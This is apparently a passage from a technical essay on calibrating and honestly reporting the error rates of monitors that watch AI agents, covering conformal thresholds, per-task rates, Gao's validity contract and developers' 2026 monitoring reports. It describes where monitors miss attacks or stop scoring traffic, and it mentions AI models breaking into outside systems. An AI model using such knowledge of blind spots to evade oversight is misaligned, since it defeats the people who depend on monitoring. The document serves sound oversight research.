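### How a novelty filter changes the guarantee

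An operator who diverts novel-looking requests to reviewers also changes which trajectories the monitor scores. The old guarantee limits false alarms to 5% of all safe trajectories on familiar tasks, but the monitor now scores only the ones that pass the filter.

Suppose the monitor has a 5% false alarm rate on safe familiar trajectories, and the filter diverts 5% of those trajectories. If 30% of the diverted trajectories would have set off the alarm, the false alarm rate on the rest falls to 3.7%. The old threshold is then higher than necessary, and the monitor misses unsafe work it could have caught. If none of the diverted trajectories would have set off the alarm, the rate on the rest rises to 5.3%. In general, the rate on the rest is at most 5% divided by the share of safe familiar trajectories that pass the filter.

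To correct this, the operator applies the same filter to the calibration set and computes the threshold from the trajectories that pass. If 475 of the 500 pass, up to 22 of them can score above the new threshold. The operator has to set the filter's cutoff on separate data, because otherwise the calibration trajectories would affect which of them pass.

This restores the guarantee for familiar work that passes the filter, but some new work passes too. In the earlier medical example, the new task makes up 10% of the work, and the overall false alarm rate is 14.5% if all the new work sets off the alarm. Suppose the filter diverts 40% of the new task, as the linear classifier in *SCOPE* did with the sentence pairs, and 5% of familiar work regardless of its monitor scores. New work then still makes up 6.6% of the work that reaches the monitor, and the false alarm rate there is 11.2%.

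Labels from only the diverted trajectories are as unrepresentative of a task as labels from only the flagged ones. To set one threshold for the whole task, an operator has to label a random sample of its trajectories, including those the filter let through.

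## Reporting coverage honestly

An operator could describe several thresholds in the running example as having "a guaranteed 5% false alarm rate". The 476th smallest score keeps the rate within 5% on average for more work of the same kind. The 484th keeps it within 5% with 95% confidence, if the 500 trajectories are independent. The 499th keeps it within 5% on average over new tasks from the same population. A reader who sees only the claim can't tell which guarantee the operator means, and none of these guarantees covers a task unlike anything in that population.

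### What a reader needs to know

The form below has an entry for each fact that decides what the claim covers.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Error | False alarms on safe trajectories |
| Unit | One trajectory, however many of its steps set off the alarm |
| Tasks covered | Jobs that customers submitted in March |
| Calibration data | 20 random tasks, 25 safe trajectories from each |
| Kind of guarantee | At most 5%, on average over calibration sets and new tasks |
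| Assumption about new tasks | They come from the same population as the 20 |
| Threshold | 499th smallest of 500 scores, frozen on April 2 with version 3 of the monitor |

Leaving out one entry can change how a reader interprets the rest. A rate of 5% per step can mean 40% per ten-step trajectory, and 500 trajectories are less informative if they came from only 20 tasks. The freeze date lets a reader check whether the operator chose the threshold before seeing any test results and whether the agent or the monitor has changed since.

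### Gao's eight-field contract

Gao proposes a more detailed form, called an Operational Validity Contract, for monitors that read a model's activations. It has eight fields, and a result applies only to the combination of entries that the researcher declared. The right-hand column gives Gao's entries for AgentDojo, a benchmark of hijacking attempts.

| Field | What it specifies | Entry for AgentDojo |
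|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see at the same moment | The visible history, up to the tool output with the planted instruction |
| Identity | What may not appear in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets | The user task |
| Timing | When the monitor takes its score | At the first call to the model after that tool output |
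| Unit | What an alarm counts against | One case, attempted ten times |
| Comparator | The rival monitor and its resources | Word frequencies, tool information and forecasts by a larger model |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | The highest safe score in each of a separate set of cases, with the order-statistic bound |
| Cost | Delay, memory, reviewers' time and lost work | False alarms against catches, with no measure of the cost of intervening |

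The contract supports three levels of claim. The lowest, representation accessibility, means a probe ranks held-out cases well, so the model's activations contain usable information about the target. The middle level, restricted predictive value, means the activations also improve on a strong monitor that sees only the visible history. The highest, alarm-policy validity, requires a threshold fixed on separate data, a measured false alarm rate, enough unsafe cases, a check that the threshold transfers, and a statement of costs.

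None of Gao's four settings reached the highest level. The monitors for high-stakes requests and refusals reached the middle level. The monitors for AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench reached only the lowest, despite AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.87. Reporting only the AUROCs would have hidden this.

The contract omits three facts that matter when deployment tasks are new. It prevents a user task from appearing in more than one dataset, but it doesn't require reporting how many different tasks the calibration units came from. On AgentDojo, 100 calibration cases could come from far fewer user tasks. The contract also has no field for the population of future tasks, although Gao notes that applying a result under a different contract requires an assumption about what stays the same. It also doesn't record how common unsafe work is, which affects the share of alarms that are correct. An operator who adopts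 the contract should add these three entries.

### Theorems, measurements and expectations

A report on new tasks usually mixes three kinds of statement. A theorem bounds the error rate if its assumptions hold. A measurement gives the error rate on the tasks tested. An expectation is a judgement about untested tasks.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) used tumour images from five hospitals, training and calibrating on three of them. Coverage met its target on new images from those three, as the theorem guarantees, but fell short on images from the other two. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the other two hospitals restored it. Any claim about coverage at a sixth hospital would be an expectation, not a guarantee, and these results give little reason for optimism without recalibration.

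The wording of a claim can blur these differences. According to the abstract of the robot study by Podolinsky and colleagues, the limits on error rates remain valid on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs. The theorem doesn't apply to those tasks, so the 86% is only a measurement of how often the observed error rate stayed within the limit. The main text more clearly describes the guarantees on unseen tasks as holding "only empirically".

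### One claim rewritten for four cases

The claim "The monitor has a guaranteed 5% false alarm rate" needs a different replacement for each kind of deployment. The first three rows of the table use thresholds from earlier examples, and the last uses invented test results.

| Deployment | What the operator can write |
|---|---|
| Same tasks, same mix | "We set the threshold on 500 safe trajectories drawn at random from March traffic. While traffic stays like March's, this method keeps false alarms within 5% of safe trajectories, on average over calibration sets. Single tasks may have higher rates." |
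| Same tasks, changed mix | "We reweighted the calibration data to 10% coding and 90% browsing. At that mix, false alarms average at most 5.4%, provided that safe coding and safe browsing still score as they did in calibration." |
| New tasks, same population | "We calibrated on 20 tasks drawn at random from customers' jobs. On further tasks drawn the same way, false alarms average at most 5%, with each task counting equally. A single new task may have a much higher rate." |
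| Novel tasks | "We guarantee no false alarm rate. On eight tasks that we held out of calibration, the rate averaged 5% and reached 24% on the worst. We don't know whether your task will be more like the average or the worst." |

The last version includes a measurement and a statement of what is unknown, but no theoretical guarantee. An operator willing to assume a limit on the size of the shift can add the kind of sensitivity statement described earlier.

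### Rates for each task and for the worst task

The last row of that table needs supporting results for individual tasks. Suppose the operator tests a frozen threshold on eight held-out tasks, using 50 safe trajectories and 20 planted unsafe ones per task. The operator also tries to set a separate threshold for a ninth task, payroll, but has only 12 safe calibration trajectories for it.

| Task | False alarms | Rate, with 95% interval | Unsafe trajectories caught |
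|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 0 of 50 | 0% (0–7%) | 18 of 20 |
| Travel booking | 0 of 50 | 0% (0–7%) | 17 of 20 |
| Web research | 1 of 50 | 2% (0–11%) | 17 of 20 |
| Data cleaning | 1 of 50 | 2% (0–11%) | 16 of 20 |
| Code review | 1 of 50 | 2% (0–11%) | 16 of 20 |
| Log analysis | 2 of 50 | 4% (0–14%) | 17 of 20 |
| Database migration | 3 of 50 | 6% (1–17%) | 15 of 20 |
| Security testing | 12 of 50 | 24% (13–38%) | 12 of 20 |
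| **Average of eight tasks** | 20 of 400 | 5% (0–12%) | 128 of 160 (80%) |
| Payroll | No finite threshold | Not applicable | Monitor off |

The interval for the average treats each task as one observation. The eight rates have a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 2.8 points, and the usual multiplier for eight observations, 2.36, gives an interval of 5% plus or minus 6.6 points. Treating the 400 trajectories as independent would have given an interval of about 3% to 8%. That interval would apply to further trajectories from these eight tasks, but it would greatly understate the uncertainty about other tasks.

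Even the wider interval is rough, because one task causes most of the variation. It also assumes the eight tasks are a random sample of the population, which isn't true of tasks the operator picked by hand.

A cluster bootstrap avoids assuming a bell curve. The operator draws eight tasks at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, keeps all the trajectories from each, recalculates the average, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Gao used 5,000 repetitions and, for high-stakes requests, resampled whole medical specialties instead of single requests. On those requests, adding activations to the text-based monitor raised detection by 26 percentage points at the 5% target, with an interval from 15 to 43 points. With only a handful of tasks, though, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, and no resample can contain a task worse than the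 worst one tested.

The worst task's rate belongs in the report, but it may be high by chance. If all eight tasks had a true rate of 5%, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would show 10% or more, but less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that any would reach 24%. Security testing showed 24%, so its true rate is above 5%.

Gao reports that, on AgentDojo at the 5% target, the transcript monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of all safe cases but on 14.3% of those involving the chat tool Slack. The Slack rate comes from only two false alarms in 14 cases, so the interval runs from 2% to 43%. The benchmark has four groups of tasks, and two false alarms would land in the same group by chance about a quarter of the time or more. Gao is right that a low overall rate doesn't protect every group equally, but this result is weak evidence that Slack is the problem.

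Average coverage can also hide low coverage in the cases that matter most. When Mehrtens and colleagues classified seven kinds of skin condition, overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

### Silent monitors and missing detection rates

The payroll row is easy to misreport. With an infinite threshold, the monitor raises no alarms on the 50 safe payroll trajectories in a test. Recording this as zero false alarms would lower the average from 5% to 4.4% and tie payroll for the best result in the table. The entry should instead give the reason and the shortfall: "No finite threshold: 12 safe trajectories available, 19 needed."

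A percentage alone is also incomplete for methods that abstain. Podolinsky and colleagues certified thresholds for only seven of 14 runs, and five of those seven met the target. Readers learn much more from these counts than from "71%", which leaves out the seven runs with no threshold.

A monitor can be off for other reasons too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report of that name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. A classifier that isn't running raises no false alarms, so a dashboard should show the share of traffic that the monitor scored.

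Reports should give detection rates alongside false alarm rates, because a monitor that never raises an alarm, like the silent payroll monitor, has no false alarms but also detects nothing. Coverage on its own has a similar weakness. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways a diagnostic tool could reach 90% coverage when choosing between "benign" and "malignant". It could give only the correct answer in 80% of cases, both answers in 10% and only the wrong answer in 10%. Or it could give both answers in 90% of cases and only the wrong answer in the rest, which would be useless to a doctor.

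The report also needs to say where the unsafe trajectories came from, especially if they were planted attacks.

### The probability that an alarm is right

Reviewers want to know how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose 1% of trajectories are unsafe, and the monitor catches 80% of them with a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 trajectories, it flags 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are real.

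In general, if π is the share of trajectories that are unsafe, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is right is

πD/(πD + (1 − π)F).

This is called the positive predictive value. It depends heavily on π, which can differ between tasks even when the monitor works equally well on all of them.

| Share of trajectories that are unsafe | Probability that an alarm is right |
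|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 64% |

The error rates also differ between tasks. On security testing, the monitor detects 60% of unsafe work and has a 24% false alarm rate, so if 1% of the work is unsafe, only 2.5% of alarms are correct. On the invoice task, the same formula gives 100% because the test produced no false alarms. But the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 7%, in which case only about 11% of alarms would be correct.

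Podolinsky and colleagues turn the formula into a lower limit on the share of alarms that are right by using the certified minimum for D and the certified maximum for F. The limit also needs a minimum for π. In their robot tests, the limit was between 58% and 71%, depending on the false alarm target. It held in every certified run on familiar tasks and in 70% to 100% of runs on unseen ones. For an agent on a new task, π is the hardest of the three numbers to supply. An operator who assumed that 10% of the work was unsafe, when the true share was 1%, would report a lower limit of 64% when only 14% of alarms were right.

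Serious incidents can be far rarer than 1%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. The first scan, which was only meant to narrow the search, therefore flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for each of these incidents. Across the full set of transcripts, even a monitor with a false alarm rate of one in a million would have raised about 480 false alarms, compared with four real incidents.

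### How developers reported monitor error rates in 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for its model Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives detailed figures for the monitors that check the company's own use of the model. One monitor reads the model's output, including its reasoning, and a second also reads the prompts. Both are language models, and Anthropic makes no conformal claim about either. The table shows some of these figures.

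| Monitor and material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Output only: conversations with models trained to misbehave | 3 of 3 |
| Output only: synthetic reasoning with harmful aims | 72% |
| Output only: internal traffic | 1.2% |
| Prompts and output: MonitorBench Hard, 20 cases run three times each | 87% |
| Prompts and output: the same cases after a long harmless transcript | 63% |
| Prompts and output: internal traffic | 1% |

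Anthropic names the test sets and publishes unfavourable results, which is better than giving a single headline figure. It also acknowledges it didn't extensively check whether some kinds of user input make the monitors more likely to miss an attack. But it gives no confidence intervals, and several samples are very small. Catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate of 37%, even if the three were a random sample. On MonitorBench Hard, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points if all 60 runs are independent, and 7.6 points if the three runs of each case always agree.

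The figure for internal traffic is the closest to a false alarm rate, since nearly all of that traffic is presumably safe. It covers all kinds of work together, so a reader can't tell whether a few tasks cause most of the flags. The second monitor appears to judge single exchanges, and most transcripts contain many. If flags were independent, a transcript with 100 monitored exchanges would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. A later filter discards 95% of that monitor's flags before people see them. Anthropic tested the filter by adding five transcripts from a staged attack exercise to a day of traffic, and four reached reviewers. Anthropic regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real cases the new version drops.

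Detection rates for each task also matter to Anthropic's larger argument. Anthropic argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack several times, so monitoring would probably reveal it. With 80% detection and independent attempts, the chance of missing all three of three attempts is 0.8%. But if the monitor catches every attack on four fifths of tasks and none on the rest, average detection is still 80%, while the chance of missing three attempts on the same kind of task is 20%.

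The share of traffic that a monitor reads also varies by kind of work. The second monitor reads a quarter of the exchanges in which the most common agent programs take actions, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. It also reads anything the first monitor flags. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that outside evaluators working inside a company test separately whether monitors cover all internal uses and whether they would detect an agent running out of control. Separate tests are useful because coverage and detection can fail independently. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents missed one because it had overlooked a set of transcripts, so a better detector would not have helped.

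Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring that covers test results and limitations separately. Later that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes to the company's monitoring systems. After such a change, the available figures describe the old system until somebody repeats the tests, so the form asks for a date and a version.

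METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not measure the monitors' error rates themselves. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

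### Whether caveats make a report unusable

A manager deciding whether to switch on a monitor may not read a table of intervals, and a long list of conditions can hide the one that matters. A vendor who writes "no guarantee on novel tasks" may also lose business to one who writes "guaranteed 5%".

The full form can go in an appendix, behind a three-sentence summary: "On familiar work, we expect about 5% of safe jobs to set off the alarm. On new kinds of work the rate is unknown, and the worst we have measured is 24%. People should review everything on a new task until you have labelled about 60 safe jobs." This summary includes only the caveats that would change what the manager does, and the rest can stay in the appendix. For a new task with 1,000 safe jobs a day, a 5% rate means 50 false alarms and a 24% rate means 240, which changes how many reviewers the manager needs to hire.

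A stronger objection to publishing everything is that a list of the tasks on which a monitor misses most attacks would help an attacker, or a misaligned model that saw the list in its training data. Anthropic says it left details of its monitors' weaknesses out of the public version of its April update because a misaligned model might see them in training. But this objection applies mainly to miss rates and gaps in coverage. Developers can usually publish false alarm rates for each task, the number of tasks and the assumption about new tasks with much less risk. They can give the rest to outside reviewers, who can publish their conclusions, including whether the withheld results are worse than the public ones.
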